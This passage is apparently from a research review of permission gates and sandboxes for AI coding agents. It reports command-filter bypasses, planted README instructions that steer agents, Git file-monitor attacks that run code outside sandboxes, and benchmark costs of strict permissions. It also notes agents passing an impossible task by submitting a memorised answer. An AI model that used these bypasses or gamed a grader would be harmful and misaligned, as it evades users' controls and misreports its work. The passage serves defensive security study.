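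One of those eight involved the text editor `sed`, as did two later entries in OSV, an open database of software flaws. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) describes a parsing error that let `sed` write to any file on the machine. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) followed in February and describes another failure to check `sed` commands properly, this time in pipelines.

Anthropic could correct each of these flaws, as supporters of exact rules would expect, but it needed several attempts at a single text filter, even with ample funding and help from researchers.

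### Counting the advisories

Li searched public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 and found 171 about ways to bypass approval for shell commands. Ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, accounted for 58 of them, or three to four a month. The other 113 all concerned OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's share partly reflects how closely people examined it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers all 470 advisories, for every kind of flaw, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The project gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling security reports, and one coordinated audit produced 73 of the advisories. A product with few advisories may be safer than OpenClaw, or researchers may have examined it less closely.

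The causes are more informative than the count. Of the 470 advisories, 77 concerned OpenClaw's rules for commands, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace that concentration to one assumption, that a gate can work out from a command's text what the command really is. They examine three flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed in February 2026:

- The gate and the shell disagreed about a line break.
- The gate didn't recognize programs that contain many smaller tools, including a shell.
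- The gate had a list of forbidden options for each tool but didn't recognize their abbreviated names.

RyotaK had found the last of these mistakes in Claude Code's gate too. Vendors don't seem to learn much from one another's advisories. Li replayed 33 attacks from published advisories against eight current gates. The strictest gate still allowed two of them, and the most permissive allowed 21.

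### How many commands can do the same thing

Advisories record only the gaps that somebody found and reported. Chen and Lin searched systematically for gaps in 1,709 denylists that users of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode had published on GitHub. The lists contain 13,332 rules.

One of their examples is a list that forbids using six common commands to display files that hold a project's secrets. But the list omits programs for copying or comparing files, which can also display a file's contents.

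To find such omissions, Chen and Lin define an operation as a change from one state of the system to another, whichever command causes it. They study seven: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. A denylist blocks an operation incompletely if it stops at least one command that performs the operation but misses at least one other. For each operation *o*, they calculate

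incomplete rate(*o*) = (lists that block *o* incompletely) ÷ (lists that block *o* at all)

This leaves out lists whose authors ignored the operation altogether, perhaps because they didn't mind it.

Their software, ShellSieve, works through the programs on a standard Debian Linux system. It gives a language model each program's manual, help text and any GTFOBins entry, and prompts it to list which of the seven operations the program can perform alone, and with what arguments. It then tries each suggestion in a sandbox. To test reading, for example, ShellSieve puts a random token in a file, runs the command and checks whether the token appears in the output. If the test fails, ShellSieve returns the error to the model, which can revise its suggestion up to five times. ShellSieve counts a suggestion only if the command has the expected effect.

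Of the lists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation. Lists from popular projects were sometimes better, but more than 44% were incomplete at every level of popularity. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list built into Claude Code and reported it to Anthropic.

They regard their figures as a lower bound because the model probably overlooked some commands. However, their way of inferring what a list's author wanted may inflate the figures. ShellSieve has no category for running code, so it treats a rule against an interpreter such as Python as an attempt to block the file operations Python can perform. Someone who forbids Python may not mind an agent reading files with `cat`, yet `cat` could then count as a way around the list. The result is most convincing for lists like the one about secrets, where the rules all appear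 to serve a single purpose.

### Why the lists have gaps

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first was that list authors don't know the commands they leave out. Using Debian's statistics on which software people install, the researchers found that less popular commands were generally more likely to get around a list. The pattern was strongest for reading, writing and creating files, but popularity made little difference for deleting them.

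The second explanation was that list authors deliberately leave out versatile commands because they need them for other work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got around a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin consider this explanation confirmed too, but the comparison doesn't show why the commands were left out. A command that can do more things is more likely to be able to do something a list was supposed to prevent, even if the list's author never thought about it.

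They rejected the third explanation, that a command's dangerous ability is hidden behind its apparent purpose. They checked short, community-written help pages that describe each command's most common uses. When the page mentioned an operation, 40.1% of commands were a way around some list, compared with 5.7% when it didn't. Most of what list authors miss is therefore in the documentation, which is difficult to cover because there is so much of it.

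To block file reading completely on the test system, a list that already blocked some of it needed 217 more commands on average. Deletion needed 54, and changing a file's permissions only three. Closing every operation that a list had tried to block took 180 additions on average and 603 at most. (The average is below 217 because many lists don't try to block reading.)

ShellSieve found all these commands in three hours, for $25 in model fees, so a vendor could generate such a list cheaply. But the list would describe only one system, and each newly installed program might add to it. A denylist would also be of little use for preventing file reads, because more than 200 commands display files and an agent can hardly work with all of them blocked. It could still be practical for a narrow operation such as changing permissions.

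### Comparing a gate's decision with what happened

Listing permitted commands avoids this problem only if those commands are harmless. Li tested this in November 2026 with ParseGap, software with the same name as the paper. The study covers eight agents: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Mistral Vibe, Qwen Code, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. Li left out closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and the study does not include Claude Code or Cursor.

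ParseGap gives each command to the vendor's own, unmodified checker and records the decision. Separately, it runs the same command in Bash in an isolated container and records which programs start and which files change. If Eff(*s*, σ) stands for the effects of command *s* on a machine in state σ, and δ(*s*) for the gate's decision, the gate commits a violation when

Eff(*s*, σ) includes a prohibited effect, and δ(*s*) = allow.

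Both conditions matter. An attack that looks alarming but does nothing can't count against a gate that allows it or in favor of one that stops it.

Li configured every agent with the same read-only policy, as far as the agent's settings allowed. The policy permitted 18 inspection tools, six Git subcommands, and limited forms of `find` and `sed`. For the test of reading tools, Li drew 57 commands from the tools' manuals and kept the 55 that had a prohibited effect. Each used only tools that the policy approved for reading, but 18 started another program and the rest changed files. The table also gives results for 405 commands that use unusual shell syntax to disguise what they do.

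| Agent | Disguised commands allowed (of 405) | Reading-tool commands allowed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 (16.4%) |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 (36.4%) |
| Codex | 3.0% | 39 (70.9%) |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 (74.5%) |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 (74.5%) |
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 (74.5%) |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 (80.0%) |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 (85.5%) |

In total, the gates allowed 282 of 440 attempts, or 64%. The dangerous features fell into three groups: arguments that name an output file, options or instructions that run another program, and variables set in front of the command.

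These percentages don't describe an agent's ordinary work, because Li chose commands that were certain to do harm. Li also tried 316 more typical commands that do more than read. The seven gates that could apply the policy allowed between 2 and 53 of them, or 0.6% to 17%. (Cline's standard check has no comparable allowlist, and it allowed 219.)

A vendor might also object that its gate applied the rule correctly, since allowing `sort` with any arguments includes allowing it to write a file. But the user who writes that rule probably thinks `sort` only displays data, and the gate gives no warning. The test therefore measures how far people can trust the common practice of approving reading tools by name.

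### Why perfect parsing wouldn't have helped

Five of the eight gates allowed 4% or fewer of the disguised commands. Three of those five still allowed more than 70% of the reading-tool commands, which take different knowledge to recognize.

For a `sort` command that writes to a file, a perfect parser would identify the program `sort`, an option and a file name. The gate still couldn't determine from this whether `sort` will read the file or overwrite it, because each tool's code, not the shell's grammar, determines what its arguments mean.

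In a more direct test, an early version of ShellPlan without detailed rules for each tool approved 58% of these same commands, and the final version approved none. Better parsing would still have prevented other failures. Li traced all the violations to 17 causes. Seven were mismatches between a gate's parser and Bash, and five came from tools' arguments, variables and redirections.

Adding a few prohibitions for each tool helps, but not enough. Mistral Vibe has 15 handwritten checks for particular programs and did better than most, but it still missed more than a third of the cases. General caution isn't a substitute for such checks. Codex's gate referred 23% of ordinary reading commands for review, the highest share of any gate in the study, and still allowed 39 of the 55 dangerous commands.

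### Trials with real models

A checker's mistake might not matter if the model refuses to propose the command or another part of the product stops it. Li therefore ran the complete, unmodified agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompts asked directly for the test commands. Li also confirmed in 56 control trials that the gates allowed harmless commands and stopped ones that the rules forbade.

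All 16 combinations of agent and model produced at least one of the effects Li was testing for. In 14 of them, this happened despite rules meant to prevent it. The other two involved Continue, which allows shell commands by default in unattended sessions.

With restrictive rules in place, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In six of the other ten trials, the model never ran a shell command. The gates' rules stopped the remaining four. In two of these, the model rewrote the command, and Mistral Vibe referred the new version for approval. In the other two, Qwen Code refused the command as Li had written it, and it was the same command both times.

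Direct prompts are a good way to confirm a gap, because they test every step from the model issuing the command to the machine running it. They can't show how often an attacker would succeed, since a real attacker has to persuade the model through a web page or a file. They also can't show whether an agent would ever choose such a command by itself.

Li examined the first question on a small scale by putting the instructions in a project's README file, the introductory document that agents often read. The attack worked in nine of nine trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and three of nine with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The trials covered only two agents, OpenCode and Roo Code, so they are weak evidence of a general success rate.

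### Listing the safe uses instead

People who favor exact rules can accept nearly all of this. The failures so far come from lists that forbid specific things or approve a whole program when only some of its uses are safe. ShellPlan instead uses positive specifications, which list each tool's permitted uses. Under read-only policies, it admitted none of the 4,174 attacks in Li's six test collections, including the 55 reading-tool commands.

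ShellPlan's specifications cover about 20 tools, whereas Chen and Lin found that one ordinary system had more than 200 commands that can display a file. ShellPlan's read-only policy refers unlisted tools for review, so a short list isn't necessarily a weakness. But its result is evidence that 20 familiar tools can be described carefully, and much weaker evidence that the rest can be.

Jing wrote both the gate and most of its tests. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) explains that this matters because developers can tune rules to a fixed set of cases until they all pass. Jing's gate gave the right answer in all 61 cases of such a set. Jing then made 50 deliberate changes to the gate's logic to see whether a wider collection of tests would detect them. The tests missed four, including one that left `su`, which switches to another user's account, off a list of privileged tools.

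Li also tested ShellPlan on attacks from outside the main collections. It admitted none of the eight GTFOBins attacks that Li had held back, and none of the 207 that several models wrote to defeat it. Those 207 aren't a random sample of possible attacks, but even if they were, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.4%.

OpenClaw, a finished product, has a smaller positive list. Its "safe bins" are a few text filters that the gate allows without further rules, provided that they process only the text passed to them and don't open files. OpenClaw tells users to treat the feature as a narrow shortcut, "not a general trust list". The specification was sensible, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), the gate checked the arguments before the shell had replaced wildcards and variables, so an approved filter could read files that the rule was meant to exclude. ShellPlan's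 second check of the arguments is meant to catch this.

### Whether software could write the specifications

Describing tools by hand is slow. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the work. Its purpose was to help other software speed up shell scripts and find bugs in them, but a gate needs similar information.

Caruca has a language model turn a command's manual into a structured list of its options and arguments. It then generates many combinations of these, runs each one in a sandbox with different files present, and records what the command reads and changes. For `rm`, which deletes files, this takes more than 8.7 million test runs. Caruca bases its description of what the command does on these records and uses the model only to interpret the manual.

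Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications for 60 commands with ones written by experts, and found that 59 were correct. In a wider set of 120 commands, Caruca produced partial specifications for 103 within an hour. This suggests that extending a positive list from 20 tools to 100 needn't take years.

Caruca would need changes before a gate could rely on it. It doesn't vary environment variables, which can make a tool start another program or write a file. It mainly records file activity, so someone would have to extend it to record the programs that a command starts. By default, it also tries no more than four options at once. Lamprou and colleagues justify that limit with a survey of about 665,000 commands in public scripts, only nine of which used more. The limit is reasonable for software that analyzes existing scripts, but an attacker could deliberately exceed it. To prevent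 this, a gate could permit only combinations that Caruca has tried.

### Evidence that would settle the question

On present evidence, nobody can list the dangerous uses of ordinary tools completely enough to rely on the list, except perhaps for a few narrow operations. It is still unclear whether people can list enough safe uses. ShellPlan makes such a list plausible for common reading tools, but most of the support comes from one researcher's tests of one version.

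The most useful next step would be a test in which outsiders attack a gate that uses positive specifications, and its developers agree not to change it until the test ends. The attackers should know all the rules and write their own cases, and someone should score each attempt by its effects, as ParseGap does. If the attackers found only a few errors, and fewer in each round, the case for exact rules would be much stronger. If they kept finding new kinds of error in tools that the developers thought they had described fully, the critics would be right even about safe uses.

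The test would also have to continue through several releases of Git and the other tools, because an update can change what a permitted option does and make a correct specification wrong. A gate that refuses unknown options blocks newly added ones, but it doesn't protect against changes to options it already permits. Nobody has published figures on how often such changes happen.

Future advisories will provide some evidence of whether this approach works, without a separate study. If vendors adopt positive specifications and new flaws mostly involve tools they don't cover, the approach is working and needs to cover more tools. If flaws continue to involve `sed`, `sort` and Git after vendors have specified those tools in detail, more rules probably won't solve the problem.

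## Programs outside the sandbox that trust a project's files

A sandbox limits only the processes that start inside it. Programs outside it, including the harness, the editor and the user's terminal, read the same project, and some of them start whatever program the project's files name. Critics of confinement argue that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a sandbox if a trusted program outside it will run the attacker's code.

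### What a sandbox stops by itself

Li tested Codex's Linux sandbox on its own, without command rules. In read-only mode, none of the 55 commands that misuse reading tools made a lasting change to a file. Codex's gate had allowed 39 of them.

The mode that lets commands write to the project is a harder test, because the sandbox must block changes to some project files and allow changes to others. Li aimed eight commands at Git's metadata, which includes a repository's settings and hooks, and the sandbox blocked them all. Another 20 commands changed ordinary project files, which this mode permits. None of the 968 attacks in a larger collection changed the files Li was monitoring outside the project.

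These tests counted only lasting changes to files. A helper program could have started inside the sandbox and read a secret without affecting the score, although Codex blocks network access by default, so the secret would have been hard to send anywhere. The results are still good evidence for confinement.

### Git commands that the harness runs itself

Li's sandbox tests covered the kind of commands an agent proposes, but harnesses also run their own commands. When a user opens a project, many harnesses run Git so they can tell the model the current branch and which files have changed.

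In the earlier example, a project's settings name a malicious program as Git's file monitor. If the agent runs `git status` in a sandbox, the monitor runs there too, but when the harness runs the same command itself, there is usually no sandbox and the monitor gets all of the user's rights. Exact rules and reviewing models don't prevent this, because they apply only to what the model proposes.

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight findings of this kind, in seven coding agents, under the name GitSpawn. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the attacker's program ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code, it could run before the user said whether they trusted the folder. In goose, an open-source agent, a code review command started the program before goose contacted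 its model.

The developer paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, compared how the vendors responded.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Published three flaw records | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic), at startup | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second path | Closed the report as a duplicate | Open in 2.1.252 |
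| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| goose | Acknowledged the report | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed the report as a duplicate | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Didn't assess the report after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |

Manifold retested the four open findings on 1 September, and the vendors may have fixed some of them since.

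Vendors marked five of Manifold's reports as duplicates, so they already knew about several of these flaws. xAI had closed an earlier report of the Grok Build flaw as "informative", a label vendors use for reports they don't regard as security problems. NCC Group, a security consultancy, points out that people disagree over which attacks users should prevent and which the vendor should. When a program runs as soon as the user opens a folder, it is hard to see how the user could prevent the attack except by not opening the folder.

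### What OpenAI disclosed about Codex

OpenAI published its record of the file monitor flaw on the same day as GitSpawn. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), Codex automatically collected information about a repository without disabling the repository's file monitor setting. An attacker who got someone to open a prepared project in Codex could therefore read, change or delete that person's files. OpenCVE rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 and records that a demonstration of the attack exists, but that the flaw isn't on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

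Version 0.131.0 of the command-line program and matching releases of the desktop program fixed the flaw. *Taming the Monorepo* (2026), a guide to Codex's performance, dates the later version 0.140.0 to 15 June, so the fix came at least eleven weeks before the public record. OpenAI advises anyone who hasn't updated not to open archives or copied folders that preserve an attacker's Git settings.

OpenAI published two related records that day. One involved a setting that tells Git where to find hooks. The other, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), involved filters, which are programs that convert files as Git stores or retrieves them. The Hacker News reports that three unrelated research groups found the three flaws. Despite the fixes for these three settings, Li found in November that Codex 0.171.0 still ran a program named in a repository's settings when Codex started, even in read-only mode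 and in a folder that the user hadn't trusted. Li is withholding the details until OpenAI fixes the flaw. Keeping Codex's startup commands away from the project's own Git directory prevented the attack.

A fourth record from the same day, MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), reports that Codex misread certain PowerShell commands and could run a file-writing Git command without asking the user. But Codex ran it as an agent command, so the default sandbox on macOS and Linux could still block writes outside the permitted folders.

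Supporters of confinement can fairly say that GitSpawn shows what happens without a sandbox, and that the harness should be confined too. Users can already do this by running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* describes a commercial alternative, a supervisor that monitors every process the harness starts. In grith's own test, a planted file monitor tried to read a decoy SSH key, and the supervisor froze the process until a person reviewed the request. Even a confined harness, however, needs a network connection and the user's login to the model provider, and a malicious program inside the same boundary could use both.

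### Why an ordinary clone doesn't carry the setting

GitSpawn doesn't work through cloning, the most common way to obtain a project. Cloning downloads the project's history into a new Git directory with new settings. The history contains the project's files but not the original repository's settings, and fetching later changes doesn't transfer those settings either. Git also doesn't allow a folder named `.git` in the history, so an attacker can't add the settings as ordinary files.

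Copying a folder is different, because a zip archive, a synchronized folder, a shared drive or a USB stick preserves the Git directory. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* repeats OpenAI's statement that an attack requires a copy with the settings intact. The attacker must therefore get such a copy to the user, which is harder than publishing a malicious project and waiting. But this is not an unusual requirement, since clients and colleagues often send each other archives.

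Harnesses also read settings from a project's ordinary files, which are copied when the project is cloned, unlike Git's own settings. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes flaws in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot that let a cloned project run code outside the sandbox after one keypress in a trust dialog. On machines that build and test software automatically, no keypress was needed.

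In August 2026, Manifold published details of a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned project could run commands before Cursor asked whether the user trusted it, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. Within three days of the bug report, Cursor stopped commands from running before the trust question. It then closed the report as informative and published no advisory.

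### Files that a confined agent writes

An attacker who can influence the agent may not need to deliver a prepared folder, since the agent can write the necessary files itself. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost all of them, the agent only had to write something that a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted. In one case, which Cursor has fixed, a sandboxed agent changed a project's copy of the Python interpreter, and an editor extension then ran it outside the sandbox.

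*Sandboxing*, part of the Zed editor's manual, gives everyday examples of programs outside the sandbox that trust a project's files. An agent could add a malicious step to a project's Makefile, which would run when the user next typed `make` in a terminal. In a Rust project, it could add code that is run automatically by the editor's language server, a program that analyzes code while the developer edits it. Some developers' command prompts also run Git each time they appear, to show the current branch. Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and download tools but none of these programs.

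### An allow rule that also removes the sandbox

OpenAI documents that an allow rule in Codex also makes the command run outside the sandbox. Li selected read-only mode and added allow rules for common reading tools. Codex would then run 39 of the 55 test commands without a sandbox, although the sandbox alone had prevented lasting changes in all 55. In ten live trials with two models, Codex never started the sandbox, and the prohibited effect occurred every time.

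A user who had permitted some harmless-looking tools therefore had less protection than one who had written no rules. In one trial, a permitted text editor started a program that another rule prohibited.

Li classifies this as a defect and reported it to OpenAI in November, but OpenAI's documentation describes it as the purpose of the rules. OpenAI (2026) says its engineers let Codex run common harmless commands outside the sandbox to speed up routine work. Its examples are commands for viewing proposed changes on GitHub and inspecting a cluster of servers, which normally need a network connection. In its configuration advice, OpenAI says rules for specific exceptions are often better than granting broad access.

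That is sensible for a tool that can't work in the sandbox. But `sort` works there, so a rule that takes it out of the sandbox saves the user at most one prompt. Codex could avoid the problem by deciding separately whether to approve a command and whether to sandbox it, as ShellPlan does.

### Git's checks on ownership

Some people think the basic mistake is letting a program run code merely because a file in an unfamiliar folder names it, whether or not a coding agent is involved.

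Git's developers acted on part of this view in April 2022 with version 2.35.2, which made Git check who owns a repository and refuse to use it if the owner is someone else. Git looks for a repository in the current folder and then in the folders above it. Before the change, another user on a shared computer could place a Git directory in a higher folder, and Git would follow its settings. Users can exempt particular folders from the check with the `safe.directory` setting. Git ignores this setting in a repository's own configuration file, so a malicious repository can't exempt itself.

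Git's ownership check protects users from other accounts on the same machine. It does little against a malicious archive, because the person who extracts the files normally becomes their owner. It also leaves users to decide which exemptions are safe. Git's error message includes the command for adding one, so somebody in a hurry can exempt a folder without looking inside it.

In October 2022, Git added a second protection, the setting `safe.bareRepository`. A bare repository has a history and settings but no working copies of the files. An attacker can hide one among a project's ordinary files, and anyone who clones the project will copy it too. The setting is off by default, but users can turn it on to make Git refuse to use a bare repository unless they name it explicitly.

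grith tested whether this second setting would have stopped GitSpawn. On Git 2.43.0, it blocked a hidden bare repository but not an ordinary repository that arrived with a malicious file monitor already configured. Blanking the file monitor setting for that one command did block it. grith sells a competing protection, but the test is simple and the result is what Git's manual would lead one to expect.

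Git itself seems unlikely to add more protection soon. The security researcher Justin Steven described this misuse of file monitors in 2022. According to grith, he recorded that Git's developers regarded such settings as features and had no plans to change how Git treats them in a repository's configuration file. Stolee's plan from the same year would have changed this, but it would have considerably disrupted existing projects.

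### VS Code's question about trust

Microsoft added a feature called Workspace Trust to VS Code in 2021. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether they trust the people who wrote its files. Until the user agrees, VS Code works in a restricted mode that disables features likely to run the project's code, such as automated tasks and debugging.

At first, VS Code could still run Git before the user had answered the prompt about whether to trust the project. According to paddo, version 1.63.1 fixed this by delaying Git until the user answered, and JetBrains fixed a similar flaw in its editors.

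Making Git wait until the user trusts the folder protects against every dangerous setting, including any that nobody has identified yet. A harness that did the same would have been safe from GitSpawn until then. Codex has a partial equivalent, since OpenAI says it may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. But this mode limits the agent's commands, and the startup flaw that Li found in November was in a command that Codex itself ran.

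The user has to decide whether to trust the folder before reading its files. Someone who opens a project to work on it has an obvious reason to say yes, and from then on the editor treats the whole folder as trusted, including files an agent adds later. The user may have been right to trust the project's authors and can still end up running something that an agent wrote under an attacker's influence.

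### Overriding dangerous settings on each call

A harness can also protect its own Git commands by overriding dangerous settings each time it runs Git, without asking the user. grith searched the program files of several Claude Code releases, starting with 2.1.263, and found text that blanks the file monitor setting, disables hooks and turns on the protection against hidden bare repositories. paddo tried a harmless file monitor on version 2.1.259, and it didn't run. Unlike a trust dialog, these overrides still apply after the user has trusted the folder.

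paddo's objection is that developers have to remember the overrides wherever a harness runs Git, and have to know every setting that needs one. Claude Code's history supports this. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped running `git status` before the user had answered the trust question. By June 2026, Manifold had found the same startup behavior again. The second path that Manifold reported in Claude Code went through a feature that Anthropic had added later, and which didn't override the setting involved. Manifold hasn't said which setting that was, so grith's findings don't establish whether newer versions have closed the path.

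Overrides can also make a harness slower. According to *Taming the Monorepo*, Codex at one point disabled file monitors in all its internal Git commands, so Git had to examine every file each time. In a project with 160,000 files, `git status` takes about 2.5 seconds without a monitor and 80 milliseconds with one. A long session may run the command hundreds of times. Since version 0.140.0, Codex keeps Git's built-in monitor but still disables any outside program that a repository names.

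grith found no mention of the file monitor setting in Codex 0.153.4, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Searching a program's file for text is a crude way to find out what the program does, so the discrepancy may not mean much. Both sources agree that Codex's developers took action against malicious file monitors.

A harness could take a stricter approach and apply ShellPlan's list of safe settings to its own Git commands, instead of listing dangerous settings. Some projects with unusual settings would fail the check, and the harness would lack the branch name and the list of changed files until the user approved those settings. That seems a small loss, because the harness collects this information only for convenience.

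### Which files a sandbox can protect

A confined agent can still leave behind files that programs outside the sandbox trust. Protecting Git's metadata rarely hinders an agent, since it seldom has a good reason to change a repository's hooks or settings. The main inconvenience is that commits also write to the Git directory, so protecting all of it interferes with them. Claude Code avoids this by protecting only part of the directory.

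Protecting a project's Git directory from an agent is hard to get right. According to Aikido, a security company, Codex's Linux sandbox could leave the directory writable before version 0.81.0, because Codex didn't make it read-only before applying its other restrictions. Cohen and colleagues got around Cursor's protection because a Git directory doesn't have to be called `.git`. Cursor fixed this flaw in version 3.0.0. Zed warns that an agent could create another repository inside the project, with settings that the agent controls. Git may follow those settings when the user later runs it in an ordinary terminal.

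Vendors can fix these mistakes without making the agent less useful. But a sandbox that made build scripts, tests and the program's own code read-only would be nearly useless for programming, though safe, because the user has asked the agent to change those files.

Users can review the changes before running anything, as Zed recommends. Review works well for a two-line Makefile change but much less well for a few thousand lines of new code. It also comes too late if a language server has already run the code. Zed suggests turning off language servers that do this, but developers then lose some of the help those servers give.

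Developers can also run the project's code in a container, so that their own tests and builds are confined too. OpenAI recommends running Codex there without its usual sandbox only for trusted projects, and warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. The container would still protect the rest of the machine, but developers have to do all their work on the project inside it. A single build in an ordinary terminal gives the project's code full access again.

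Cohen and colleagues propose requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that makes other programs run automatically. They also want harnesses to record whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. Requiring approval would be practical for editor tasks and similar settings, which seldom change. Requiring it for ordinary source code would bring back the constant prompts that sandboxes were supposed to reduce.

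A user who types `make` has chosen to run the project's code, and developers have always taken that risk with code from their colleagues. Other programs can run project code without the user choosing to, such as when the user opens a folder or the shell prompt shows the current branch. These programs could wait for permission or ignore the project's settings, usually without much loss to the user. When people run the code on purpose, a sandbox around the agent only delays the harm until they run it, which helps if they use the time to read what the agent wrote.

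## What strict permissions cost in finished work

When permissions are too strict for an agent to install a package or run a test, the user has to finish the work. Researchers have measured this loss mainly by tightening the sandbox around agents and by running the same agents under different permission checks.

### Twelve agents under three levels of restriction

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost of a sandbox in August. Their software, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. They ran 12 pairs of model and harness three times on every task at each of three levels:

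- **No restrictions:** the agent runs as root, Linux's administrator account, and can write anywhere and connect to any site.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights, but nothing else changes.
- **Strictest:** the agent can also write only to its workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders, and can connect to only 205 listed addresses, which include GitHub and the main package registries.

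Linux enforces these limits on every process the agent starts. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent discovered a limit only when a command failed with an ordinary system error.

| Model and harness | Success, no restrictions | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23.0% |
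| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 30.8% |
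| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34.4% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |

Under the strictest permission level, every pair finished fewer tasks and cost more. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success, 7.1 points, but its cost rose the most, by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, by 16.0%, but its success fell by 18.0 points, almost as much as the largest drop, 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

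Each result applies to a model and harness together, because the harness strongly affects success. When Davidovich and colleagues moved Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success rate without any restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%, a larger drop than any the sandbox caused. Small differences between pairs don't mean much, because each task had only three trials.

For most pairs, losing administrator rights caused the largest drop in success. A coding agent on a developer's own machine usually runs as an ordinary user anyway, so a sandbox there would probably reduce success by less than the full drop in the table. But the strictest level still lets agents download from the main package registries. Boundary-Bench didn't test a sandbox with no network access, which is Codex's default.

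The costs cover model tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, but not the machine the agent works on. *TideSand* (2026) puts processor and memory costs at 16.4% of the total for GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, on a newer version of Terminal-Bench. For cheap models, a rise in token costs may therefore be a poor measure of the rise in total cost.

### Seven tasks that no permitted solution could complete

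A sandbox can make a task impossible, in which case failing it isn't evidence about the agent's ability. To find such tasks, Davidovich and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench's own solution to each task under the strictest permission level. The solutions still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote new solutions that stayed within the limits, for example by installing a tool in the workspace instead of a system folder.

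The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution. Six explicitly require the agent to put programs, packages, settings or logs in folders that the sandbox makes read-only. The seventh requires a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that isn't on the list of allowed sites. The grader checked only the answer, so agents still passed the seventh task in 13 trials by submitting the expected number, apparently from memory.

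Some graders were also too narrow. One task requires a working copy of the database program SQLite, but the grader checked only the location where an administrator would install it. At the strictest permission level, no trials passed before the researchers corrected the grader, and 80.6% passed afterward.

Strict permissions lowered average success from 72.5% to 65.1%, with the graders corrected and the seven impossible tasks left out. Losing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 percentage points.

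Nearly all of the remaining loss came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs were 2.59 times as high on average. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. An organization could therefore estimate a sandbox's effect before adopting it by running its usual build and test scripts inside the sandbox and seeing which break.

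### How agents behaved when blocked

Agents gave up early in 2.4% of runs without restrictions and 2.7% under the strictest permission level. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

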